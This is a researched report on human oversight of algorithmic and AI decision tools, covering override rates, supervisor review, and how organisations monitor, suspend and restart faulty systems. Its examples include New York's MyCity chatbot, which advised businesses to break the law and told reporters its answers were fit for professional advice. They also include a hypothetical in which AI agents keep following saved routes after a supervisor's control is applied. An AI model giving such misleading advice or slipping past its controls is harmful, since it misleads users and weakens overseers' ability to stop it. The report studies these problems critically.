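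### Staff who almost never override, and staff who often do

Polish job centres had the opposite problem to the bail court. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reported early statistics indicating that staff changed the result of their system for sorting job seekers in just under 1 case in 100. If the system misplaced 100 of every 1,000 people (an invented figure), staff would have corrected fewer than 10 of those mistakes, even if every change they made was right.

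Job centre staff held back from overriding the system mostly because they lacked time and partly because they feared their supervisors, not because they trusted it. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres described the profiling as useless in their daily work.

The official figure may also understate how often staff disagreed with the system. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), which draws on interviews, documents and statistics, found that some staff worked around the system without openly correcting it. In the computer-based interview, for example, job seekers described their main obstacle to finding work, and an employee had to match the answer to one of 22 options, which fed into the score. An employee who chose an option to get a particular result would in effect override the system without leaving a record, so it would look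 to the designers as if staff almost always accepted its results.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied overseers who had more time and no supervisor to fear. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. They earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done in an earlier task. A third worked alone. The others had advice from either a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

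The warning didn't make participants more sceptical. They were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and not very likely to follow either. Even when a model put one applicant two grades ahead of the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference paper on the experiment, calls this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm, and reports observing no automation bias.

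The advice still changed whom participants chose, so operators can absorb a model's bias even when they reject much of its advice. Without a model, participants had favoured women over comparable men. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic one, which also led participants to discriminate against Italians.

The experiment also shows that whether an override is correct depends on the standard used to judge it. Most participants would have earned more by following either model every time. But rejecting the generic model's preference for a man could be the right decision under discrimination law even if it lost the participant money. In follow-up interviews, participants said that they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. An organisation that wants operators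 to catch discriminatory advice has to tell them that such advice counts as an error.

Operators may be more willing to rely on good advice if they can adjust it. People often stop using an algorithm once they learn that it makes mistakes, even if it forecasts better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Across three studies, participants made forecasts for money and could use either their own forecasts or an imperfect algorithm's. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This was true even when they could make only very small changes.

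A small adjustment keeps the final forecast close to the algorithm's, which limits the damage from a false alarm but also prevents the adjustment from repairing a badly wrong forecast. It has no obvious equivalent when the choice is whether to detain or release someone. The approach therefore suits estimates and amounts, with a separate way to reject the advice entirely when something has gone seriously wrong.

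### Advice from language models

None of these findings concerns advice from a language model. The Polish system ran from 2014 to 2019, and the bail data end in 2020. The Commission's researchers ran their experiment in 2023 with small statistical models trained on data from 528 people, and the mammogram study used an invented product. In those settings the advice was a score, a category or a short recommendation. A language model can give an official several paragraphs about benefit rules in which only one sentence is wrong. To avoid the mistake without losing the good advice, the official has to reject only that sentence.

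Fluent, confident language may also make an answer seem more reliable than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, says that generative models could plausibly increase automation bias for this reason, but that the studies it identified had not tested this directly. Clinicians' hit and false-alarm rates with scores and image markings therefore may not apply to chatbots.

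In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which specialists in psychology and computer science oversaw OpenAI's o4-mini model as it marked student tests. The specialists had 20 minutes to check the marks on two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about looking for undeserved points where they knew the model was weak, or concentrating on borderline cases.

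The workshops examined what overseers need, so they don't show how many wrong marks each approach would catch. But the arithmetic supports checking selectively, where the model is weak. Suppose that 10% of all marks are wrong, but 40% are wrong among borderline answers. An overseer who catches 60% of the wrong marks on borderline answers could reject up to 40% of the right ones before doing more harm than good. Checking these answers makes each minute more useful and leaves more room for false alarms.

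### Who takes the blame

Many policies assume that operators can override faulty recommendations. The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 such policies. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot perform the oversight that the policies ask of them. As a result, he argues, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, and let the agencies that use these algorithms and the companies that sell them avoid responsibility for harm by blaming the operator who could have stopped it.

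Green helped run one of the experiments behind the first argument. As Barot describes it, participants saw an algorithm's score and estimated the risk that a defendant would reoffend. Their estimates were worse than the algorithm's, and they could not judge how well they or the algorithm had done. They were also biased against certain defendants, which amplified the bias in the score.

Chiodo and colleagues make the argument about blame using researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone". An operator can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the system, which stays in use, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Chiodo and colleagues also sort failures of human oversight into five groups. Only one group concerns the operator personally, and it includes fatigue, automation bias and lack of courage. The others are faults in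 the machine, the workflow, the interface, and outside conditions such as unreasonable laws, and an operator with 15 seconds per case can do little about any of them.

The main objection to Green is that some operators have information that the system lacks. One bail judge in ten improved on the algorithm, apparently by using such information. Radiologists caught the brain bleeds that the software missed in the emergency-scan comparison, and child-protection staff in Allegheny County rejected many of the scores that a technical fault had distorted. If every recommendation had been binding, operators could not have used this information, and nobody handling a case could have stopped a system that had suddenly gone wrong.

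This is a good argument for keeping the right to override, but it doesn't justify the policies that Green criticises. Those policies give every operator the same task on the assumption that the typical operator can do it, but nine out of ten judges did worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy will be right everywhere, because a policy's effect depends on the skill of the people who carry it out. Green would require an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm, and to present that evidence to the public. The bail results support requiring evidence, because the court could not have told whether overrides did any good from the judges' authority to override or from how often they used it.

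The court also could not have picked out the better judges from their personnel files. They resembled the other judges in age, politics and years of experience. The one notable difference was that far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement, but a judge's work history is a poor substitute for checking what happened after each override.

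## How supervisors control overrides

A bail judge can override the algorithm without anyone's permission. But most caseworkers, nurses and claims handlers have a supervisor, and their employer can choose which of their decisions the supervisor checks.

In the simplest arrangement, the operator decides alone. This takes no extra time, but nobody catches the operator's mistakes in accepting wrong advice or rejecting good advice. An employer can instead require a supervisor to approve every departure from the advice. The supervisor can stop bad overrides, but never sees the cases in which the operator accepted wrong advice. Having a second person review every case can catch both kinds of error, but takes much more time. An organisation can also name a third person to settle disagreements between the first two. This only helps if the first two form their opinions independently, because a reviewer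 who always agrees with the operator will never refer a case to the third person.

We can compare the four using the operator in the earlier example, who caught 60 of 100 wrong recommendations and rejected 45 of 900 right ones. We assume, again with invented figures, that anyone who checks an override or settles a disagreement is right four times in five. We also assume that a reviewer who rechecks advice the operator accepted does as well as the operator, catching 60% of the wrong recommendations in it and rejecting 5% of the right ones.

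| Arrangement | Extra checks | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator decides alone | 0 | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Supervisor must approve departures | 105 | 52 | 9 | 61 |
| Second person reviews every case and prevails | 1,000 | 28 | 52 | 80 |
| Second person reviews every case, tie-breaker settles disagreements | 1,115 | 23 | 25 | 48 |

Supervisor approval removes a net 24 errors for 105 checks, which is relatively few checks per error. But the supervisor also blocks 12 good overrides, so more wrong advice is followed than if the operator had decided alone. If following wrong advice does three times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the two effects cancel out and approval does not reduce total harm.

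Reviewing every case takes almost ten times as many checks as approval and leaves more errors. Only 40 of the 895 recommendations that the operator accepted are wrong, so the reviewer raises more false alarms on those cases (43) than they catch errors (24). But if wrong advice does three times the harm, full review does better than approval. The tie-breaker does best on either measure, but it needs a third opinion on about 115 cases.

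These figures make the larger arrangements look better than they are, because they are calculated as if each person makes mistakes independently. Two people who read the same score on the same screen will tend to miss the same things. The table also leaves out the effect of approval on the operator. In the override model, having to ask a supervisor raises c, so an operator with doubts may accept the advice to avoid the conversation, and the supervisor will never hear of the case.

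### Allegheny's high-risk and low-risk protocols

In Allegheny County, a second person reviews every case, and one kind of override is deliberately made harder. Since August 2016, staff on the county's child-protection hotline have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates how likely a court is to remove a child from home within two years. A call screener takes the report, gathers records and runs the tool, which gives each child a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20. The screener sees only the highest score in the household and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation whenever a report alleges abuse, so the score matters only for the remaining reports, which mainly concern neglect.

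For the highest and lowest scores, the screen shows a label instead of a number and selects a decision by default. The table lists the rules that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services published in April 2024.

| Protocol | When it applies | Default |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | Score of 18 to 20, with at least one child under 16 | Investigate |
| Low-risk | Score of 1 to 12, with every child aged 7 or older | Do not investigate |
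| None | All other cases | None; staff see the number |

Supervisors can change either default, and the county says they do so regularly. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) explain in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that a screener needs a supervisor's explicit approval to close a high-risk case without an investigation, but not to investigate a low-risk one. They give different limits for the low-risk protocol (a score below 11 and no child under 12) and note that these have changed over time. The county's current web page, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as in use but lists no thresholds.

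The extra hurdle makes sense if the county considers it worse to miss a child in danger than to investigate a family unnecessarily. That choice burdens families, since an investigator visits the home and may speak to teachers and relatives.

Supervisors spend less time on each decision than screeners do because they rely on the screener's report. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, watched two supervisors make 14 decisions with the tool in an hour and a half, or about six and a half minutes each. Screeners spend 25 to 35 minutes on a call and its report. The county makes more than 80 such decisions a day, which would take nearly nine hours of supervisors' time at that pace. A supervisor can spot weak reasoning in the report or send it back for more information, but has not heard the call.

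### How often supervisors overrode the tool

Early versions of the high-risk rule were labelled "mandatory screen-in", meaning that the case had to be investigated, but in practice staff could depart from the rule. From December 2016 to November 2018, they followed 61% of these automatic recommendations, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). They departed from the other 39%, whereas Polish job centre staff changed fewer than 1% of results.

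An earlier study, which the county cites in its 2024 summary, found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of the mandatory recommendations. Two later analyses of the county's records found that staff investigated 66% and 63% of flagged cases, much closer to the 61%. The studies cover overlapping periods and exclude different kinds of cases, so the differences between their results are not evidence of a trend.

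The tool still changed decisions. Before its launch, staff investigated 58% of the cases that would have received the mandatory flag, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The share of all reports investigated stayed at about 45%, because staff investigated fewer of the low-scoring and moderate cases. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) report these figures in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and attribute the increase to the tool because they found no other change in policy or in the mix of calls at the time.

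A default that takes effort to undo can also make treatment more even. Before the tool was introduced, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving White children. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool narrowed this gap by about three points, mostly among high-risk reports, where the default applies. Two of those colleagues, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped build the tool, which is a reason for others to try to replicate the result. The county's 2019 evaluation found no increase in consistency among 11 screeners, but with so few people it could have detected only a very large change.

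### The fault that displayed the wrong scores

The bail judges showed that people can frequently override an algorithm without choosing the right cases. In Allegheny, a software fault let researchers check whether people chose the right cases, using errors that no ethics board would have let them introduce deliberately for real families. Some database queries returned zero for facts the county had on record, so the tool displayed some wrong scores. Most scores were correct or close, and the wrong ones were usually too low.

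De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with corrected ones, using 11,802 reports from before and after the launch. Staff investigated 66% of all cases that displayed a mandatory flag, but 57% of those that displayed it only because of the fault. The clearest evidence comes from cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, in the middle of the scale. Staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the rest. They investigated cases that warranted the mandatory flag at about the same rate however low the displayed score was.

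Investigators never see the score, so their decisions provided an independent check. Among the families they visited in that middle band, they offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low and to 15% of the others. Hotline staff had evidently noticed something in these cases that the faulty score left out.

The evidence on false flags is weaker. Staff still investigated more than half of the wrongly flagged cases, and nobody can tell how many they would have investigated anyway. The corrected score, though better calculated, may also be wrong about a child. Conditions favoured the staff too, because they could open the records that the software had misread and they had learned to make these decisions without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired after the launch would do as well.

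In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) analysed 14,475 reports and found no evidence that experience affected how well screeners compensated for the fault, although newer permanent staff followed the score slightly more closely in general. Staff corrected for scores that were too low far more than for scores that were too high. Among otherwise similar cases, a score that was too low raised the chance of an investigation by about 12 percentage points, while one that was too high reduced it by less than four. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that overestimates may be harder to recognise, or that staff worry more about missing a child in danger.

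The approval rule does nothing to offset this. It makes it harder to close a case with a high score, and staff were already correcting scores that were too high less often than other errors.

The fault lasted until February 2019, two and a half years after the launch, and the screeners did not know about it. They compensated for it case by case, but no one treated their disagreements as a warning about the software. Supervisors saw every case and could have tallied the overrides. A cluster in which the screener had noted "long history, low score" might have led someone to the faulty queries sooner.

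### Pressure to agree

Allegheny's staff often had good reasons to disagree with the tool. Kawakami and colleagues interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. In one case, staff overrode a high score because it seemed to come mainly from the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, they investigated despite a low score because the caller had described a worrying relative visiting the family. Screeners also discounted repeated reports that they thought were retaliation between parents in a dispute, since such reports could raise the score whether or not they were true.

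Supervisors knew little more about the tool than the people they supervised. The county had told staff very little about how it weighed information, for fear that they would enter data selectively to get the score they wanted. A supervisor asked to approve an override could therefore assess the allegations but had to guess why the score was high. Staff learned by experience, sometimes by betting on the next score. They also discussed puzzling scores with colleagues across the room, so more people influenced a hard case than the one screener and one supervisor in the official chain.

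The Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledges in its summary of the interviews that some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool and some were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. They also felt that the county discounted their feedback. These findings are compatible with the high override rate, because a case in which a screener gave in to pressure looks like ordinary agreement. The 61% may therefore include cases where the screener would have objected under a different rule. The study interviewed 13 people, too few to estimate how many. The county concludes from the wider research that its staff use the tool prudently, and the evidence from the fault mostly supports that, at least for scores that were too low.

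### A score without a default

Douglas County in Colorado introduced a similar score, also from 1 to 20, but caseworkers are free to ignore it. They discuss each report in teams and reach a view before they open the score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, obtained recordings of 41 meetings about 207 reports. The county had randomly assigned teams to see the score or work without it.

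In those discussions, a high score changed the decision twice. In one case, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but a score of 16 led a colleague to insist that nobody had ruled abuse out. In the other, a score of 20 led the team to alert colleagues already working with the family. Otherwise, caseworkers welcomed scores that matched their own judgment and found middling ones useless. When a score contradicted their judgment, they looked for flaws in the tool, saying that it relied too much on old history, gave too much weight to factors such as alcohol, or lacked information about the family's current circumstances. Eiermann and colleagues found no statistical association between the scores and the decisions.

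Some of these criticisms were fair, since the tool did not use the contents of the new report. But the teams never questioned the tool when it agreed with them, even though the same flaws could have made it agree by accident. Forming a view first, as Herrmann recommends, protected them from automation bias but also made them hard to persuade. A tie-breaker from outside the room could have helped. If every report that a team wanted to close despite a score of 19 or 20 had gone to this person, the team would have had to defend its explanation to someone who had not already accepted it.

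One team worried that a supervisor might reverse its decision "because of the score". This was an isolated remark, but it indicates that a second review can increase the influence of a score that is not formally binding. Caseworkers who expect a supervisor to follow the score may start to follow it themselves.

Allegheny's score shifted decisions and Douglas County's hardly did, which is consistent with the default and the approval rule causing much of the difference. But the comparison is loose, because the counties differ in size and population, the tools used different records, and Douglas County's caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

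### Managers who set a target for agreement

Supervisors can control overrides without reviewing them, by measuring how closely staff follow the software. One dispute over this practice involves naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth. naviHealth manages rehabilitation after hospital stays for members of Medicare Advantage plans, which are government-funded private insurance plans mainly for older people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility.

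In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's estimates, and later tightened the target to 1%. According to STAT, which drew on internal documents and former employees, staff who deviated too far from the estimates risked discipline or dismissal.

A margin of 1% leaves very little room for judgement, since it comes to less than five hours on an estimated stay of 20 days. If the target applied to an average, a case manager with 50 such patients would have ten days to share among them, and one patient who needed an extra fortnight would exceed that allowance. In Allegheny, a supervisor had to consider the reasons for an override before refusing it, whereas a target of this kind penalises good and bad overrides alike because it measures only the distance from the estimate.

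UnitedHealth replied that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. It said the estimate is a guide that helps care providers and families plan, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. This reply addresses the charge that software denied the care, but not how freely the staff who prepared those decisions could depart from the estimate, which is what the former employees described to STAT.

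The estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in the same month. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several of their claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. According to the plan documents, clinical staff and doctors made coverage decisions, so the court could examine whether the insurer had followed that process. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

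### Two reviewers in New Zealand

New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) has two people review a claim flagged by its software before deciding to stop someone's payments. ACC pays weekly compensation to people who cannot work because of an injury. Its HICO tool uses a large language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, to search medical notes, letters and transcripts of conversations and flag claims that may no longer qualify. A case manager looks at each flagged claim and can refer it to a medical advisor, who assesses whether the injury still explains the person's symptoms.

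*ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider* (Bradley, 2026) uses internal documents to describe a trial that began in October 2025. The tool sorted claims into "suspend", "client on track" and "cannot assess". Only those marked "suspend" went to the case manager, who had to treat them as high priority and review them within 72 hours. The instructions for referring a claim included the prompt "why you think incapacity is not related to the covered injury", which presupposes that the two are unrelated. The standard question to the medical advisor was more neutral, asking whether the clinical information supported a link between the symptoms and the injury.

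The advisors recommended suspension for 23.5% of the claims that came through HICO, so they did not simply approve what reached them. The rate was about 15% when staff picked the claims by hand. The increase may mean that the tool finds more claims that should end, or that advisors are more willing to suspend a claim after a "suspend" label and a leading prompt. The trial figures cannot separate these explanations, because the advisors did not assess the same claims with and without the flag.

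ACC says that the tool, rolled out in June 2026, makes no decisions or recommendations and only points staff to claims worth reviewing. By early December it had flagged about 2,100 claims. *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions* (Walton, 2026) reports that half of the reviews changed nothing. In the other half, ACC increased, modified or suspended the person's support, but its deputy chief executive could not say how many fell into each group. Without that split, outsiders cannot tell whether the two reviewers are mainly confirming that flagged claims were suspect or finding people who need more help.

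Warren Forster, a lawyer and advocate for injured people, accused ACC of using the tool to cut costs aggressively, which ACC denies. ACC sent 68,147 suspension letters in the first ten months of 2026, up from 17,310 in all of 2021. HICO can account for very little of that rise, since even if every changed claim had ended in a suspension, the total would be about 1,050 letters, or 1.5% of those sent in 2026. ACC attributes much of the increase to a new practice of sending the letter when a medical certificate expires.

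Two reviewers in sequence offer less protection than two independent opinions would, because the medical advisor sees a claim only after the tool and the case manager have both found grounds for doubt. ACC listed staff over-reliance on the tool as a risk of a wider rollout. Advisors also need to feel free to disagree. In an unrelated pay dispute, the Association of Salaried Medical Specialists complained in *Employment Disputes* (2026) that ACC had refused to guarantee these doctors the right to speak publicly about patient safety.

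### When instructions conflict

Pilots may have seconds to decide, whereas ACC's reviewers have days. In 2002, a crew had to choose between opposite instructions from a human controller and an automated advisory system.

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and advises the pilots to climb or descend if a collision is imminent. When both aircraft have TCAS, their units coordinate so that one advises its crew to climb and the other advises its crew to descend. The pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves.

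On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were converging at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was working alone while a colleague rested, noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. About seven seconds later, TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, advised the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. One of the Russian pilots pointed out the contradiction, but the crew kept following the controller, who repeated the instruction without knowing what TCAS had advised. The cargo crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

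The aircraft collided because each crew obeyed a different source of advice. Either source could have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had obeyed it. German investigators found that the international rules, national rules and operating instructions on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the Russian crew had no clear order of precedence.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, rewrote its procedures in 2003. Pilots must now follow a TCAS advisory to climb or descend even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports that it is responding to an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change its flight path until the crew reports that the danger has passed. This prevents the controller from issuing further instructions that conflict with the advisory.

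This rule settles conflicts when there is no time to consult a person. It gives the machine priority for reasons particular to aviation. The manoeuvre selected by the unit in the other aircraft depends on this crew complying, and the controller may not know what either unit has advised. No second system depends on staff following a child-protection score, and the screener who took the call usually has information that the tool lacks. In Allegheny, the same rule would have forced staff to act on every score that the fault distorted.

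Hospitals, insurers and welfare agencies can decide in advance who has the final say, and tell everyone involved. Allegheny did so by giving supervisors the final decision. If STAT's account is accurate, naviHealth's staff received conflicting instructions, because company policy described the estimate as a guide but managers required them to stay within 1% of it.

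## How a system in use is suspended and restarted

When staff at Allegheny County's child-protection hotline corrected for a faulty score, they helped only that family, because the faulty database queries stayed in place and distorted the next score too. Staff had to repeat the correction for as long as the fault lasted.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a fault causes bad advice in ten cases a week and staff catch 60% of it. They would miss four bad recommendations a week, or about 520 over the two and a half years that Allegheny's fault lasted. If 20 people share the work, each would see bad advice only once every two weeks on average and would have little reason to suspect the software.

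Operators cannot override advice that a faulty system fails to give. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money, Turns Out To Require a Lot of Expensive Humans* describes a tool at Penn Medicine, a hospital group in Philadelphia, that was meant to prompt doctors to have a conversation that could spare patients unnecessary chemotherapy. Ravi Parikh, the oncologist who led a study of the tool, said it failed hundreds of times to prompt them.

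A gradual decline is also hard to see from a single case, so someone has to count errors across cases to notice it. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness to temporal dataset shift in clinical medicine* tested a sepsis model, built on intensive-care records from 2008–2010, on patients from 2017–2019. Among 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than in 2008–2010.

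### What an organisation needs before it can stop a system

To suspend a system, an organisation needs a sign that something is wrong and someone with the authority to act on it. It also needs a technical way to switch the system off, another way of doing the work, and a way to tell users.

The switch may turn off alerts, hide a score or restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o model in 2025. Turning off new advice can leave old advice in circulation. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, imagine a delivery network run by many AI agents, in which a supervisor closes a region by withholding new routes. The control still operates, but some agents have saved the old routes, so vehicles keep arriving. A suspended risk score could cause the same problem if it remains in case files or in a priority list that another program built from it.

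The fallback may be slow. The Mayo Clinic's specialists took more than twice as long to outline arteries when an algorithm failed. In a letter to industry, APRA (2026), which regulates Australian banks, insurers and pension funds, asked firms for "credible fallback processes" wherever AI supports critical operations. It had examined a group of large firms in late 2025 and found that few had robust contingency plans or had tested how they would replace a critical AI supplier.

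Telling staff that a tool has been suspended matters most when the tool produces only alerts. A nurse who does not know that the alerts are off may take their absence as a sign that the patient is safe.

A suspension can cover the whole system or only certain cases, functions or users, as when the committee in the head-scan example limited the tool to certain patients. A partial suspension keeps the rest of the advice available, but it works only if the organisation can tell which cases the fault affects before anyone uses the advice. In Allegheny nobody knew that some queries were returning zeros, so nobody could have identified the affected cases at first. An organisation in that position can suspend the whole system, then narrow the suspension as it learns more.

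### Michigan's sepsis alerts

The University of Michigan's hospitals used software called the Epic Sepsis Model to score patients' chances of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in the next six hours. A score of 6 out of 100 set off an alert. When COVID-19 patients began to arrive in 2020, nurses reported more alerts than they could handle. The hospital's committee for clinical AI paused the alerts in April, between three and four weeks after the first COVID-19 admission. The committee's head, Karandeep Singh, said the nurses found the level "untenable" (quoted in Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals*).

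*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021), which Singh co-wrote, later checked the nurses' impression against records from Michigan and three other health systems. The table gives combined daily figures for the 24 hospitals.

| Week beginning (days after first COVID-19 case) | Patients | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
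| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with an alert stayed at 9% or 10%. If the hospitals had agreed in advance to act when that share passed 12%, they would have acted in the third week. Michigan paused its alerts in the fourth. A rule based on the number of alerts would probably have taken longer to trigger, because the hospitals were cancelling routine surgery and had fewer patients. In the third week, the number of alerts was only 13% above its earlier average. The right measure and limit are, however, easier to choose in hindsight.

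Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so neither number shows that it was wrong. The patients who remained were sicker, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct. The researchers point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short. Michigan's committee could therefore justify the pause by the nurses' workload without first determining whether the software was faulty.

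The hospital probably lost little by pausing the alerts. Researchers had compared the model's alerts with patient records at Michigan from 2018 and 2019. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis while sending alerts for 18% of all patients, according to a summary by the NHLBI, the US research institute for heart, lung and blood diseases. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that a patient with an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis, so staff had to assess about eight patients to find one case. At those rates, a pause removes about 180 alerts for every 1,000 hospital stays, about 22 of them for patients with sepsis. Doctors would have recognised some of those cases without an alert.

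### Fixed triggers and discretion

Michigan's committee used its discretion, whereas the team behind COMPOSER, another American sepsis tool, set limits in advance. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* describes how the team continuously monitored the data and the model's performance, and retrained the model if performance fell below a set level. APRA now expects company boards to have "clearly defined triggers" for acting when AI does not work as intended.

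When the trigger for suspending a system is fixed in advance, nobody has to persuade a reluctant manager that the problem is serious enough, and nobody is blamed if the stop turns out to be unnecessary. But a trigger detects only problems that someone thought to measure. An upper limit on the number of alerts would have missed the fault at Penn Medicine, where doctors received too few prompts. A trigger also requires regular measurement, and Parikh told KFF Health News that many institutions do not routinely monitor their algorithms.

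People with discretion can respond to problems that nobody foresaw, but they can also find reasons to wait. An organisation can therefore set a fixed limit at which it must suspend the system, and let the person responsible suspend it sooner. For a chatbot, the limit could be based on a set of test questions with known answers. If the bot gives an employer unlawful advice about wages, it stops answering questions about wages until someone has corrected it.

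### New York's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about city rules. On 29 March 2024 two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, reported that it was advising people to break the law. It said that employers could take workers' tips, that businesses could refuse cash and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers.

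Four days later Mayor Eric Adams confirmed that the bot would stay online while staff fixed it, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior* (2024). The city had changed the bot's page to call it "a beta product" and to tell users not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. When the reporters asked that same day, the bot told them they could use it for professional business advice.

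Adams argued that the city would improve the bot by finding and fixing its problems, and his chief adviser compared it to MapQuest, an online map service that had also made mistakes in its early days. Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called the decision "reckless and irresponsible" (NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*). Staff could have used real questions to improve the bot on a version that the public could not reach. Without the bot, business owners would also have had an unusually good fallback in the more than 2,000 city web pages about running a business that it was supposed to draw on.

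The city later improved some answers and seemed to restrict the kinds of question the bot would take, which amounts to a partial suspension. It never took the whole bot offline for repair. In January 2026, while discussing a $12 billion budget gap, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team had seen the articles and suggested the bot as a possible saving. The bot was gone by 4 February, just over 22 months after the first report.

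The signal was the same in 2024 and 2026, but the person with the power to act on it had changed. Adams had launched the bot and praised it in public, so stopping it would have meant admitting his own failure, whereas Mamdani could blame his predecessor. The stated reason for stopping it had also changed, from accuracy to money, so a cheaper bot that gave the same answers might have lasted longer.

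The notice on the bot's page said that its "beta test has ended" and directed visitors to the city's main website. It would not have helped a restaurant owner who had followed the bot's advice and started taking a share of the staff's tips.

In 2025 the city council passed a law creating an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, partly to set up a process for public complaints and corrective action. The office was due by June 2026, and the city had budgeted $1.4 million for six staff, but in July City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign of the office.

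### Australia's rule for faulty financial advice

Automated financial advice in Australia may reach the client without a human adviser reviewing it. The client answers questions online, receives a recommendation and decides whether to invest. No professional is there to notice a strange recommendation, and few clients could recognise one.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) expects a firm to suspend automated advice if it detects an error in the algorithm that is likely to cause clients a loss or breach financial services law (*Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients*, 2016). The firm should start repairs immediately and give no advice until it has corrected the error. The conditions for suspension are set in advance, but someone still has to judge whether a loss is likely.

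The licensed firm has the power to stop the system, even if another company built the software. ASIC expects the firm to employ at least one person who understands the reasoning, risks and rules behind the algorithm, though not necessarily the code. It does not specify who in the firm should order a stop, or how long that may take.

ASIC warns that suspending the algorithm will probably not be enough. The firm should also find and contact the clients who received bad advice, and compensate those who lost money. If the error is a reportable breach, the firm must notify ASIC within 30 days of first having reasonable grounds to believe it is one. Firms must also be able to trace seven years of changes to their algorithms, which would help them work out who received advice from a faulty version. ASIC also advises firms to check their insurance, because an insurer may treat many clients' losses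 as one claim if they come from one flawed algorithm.

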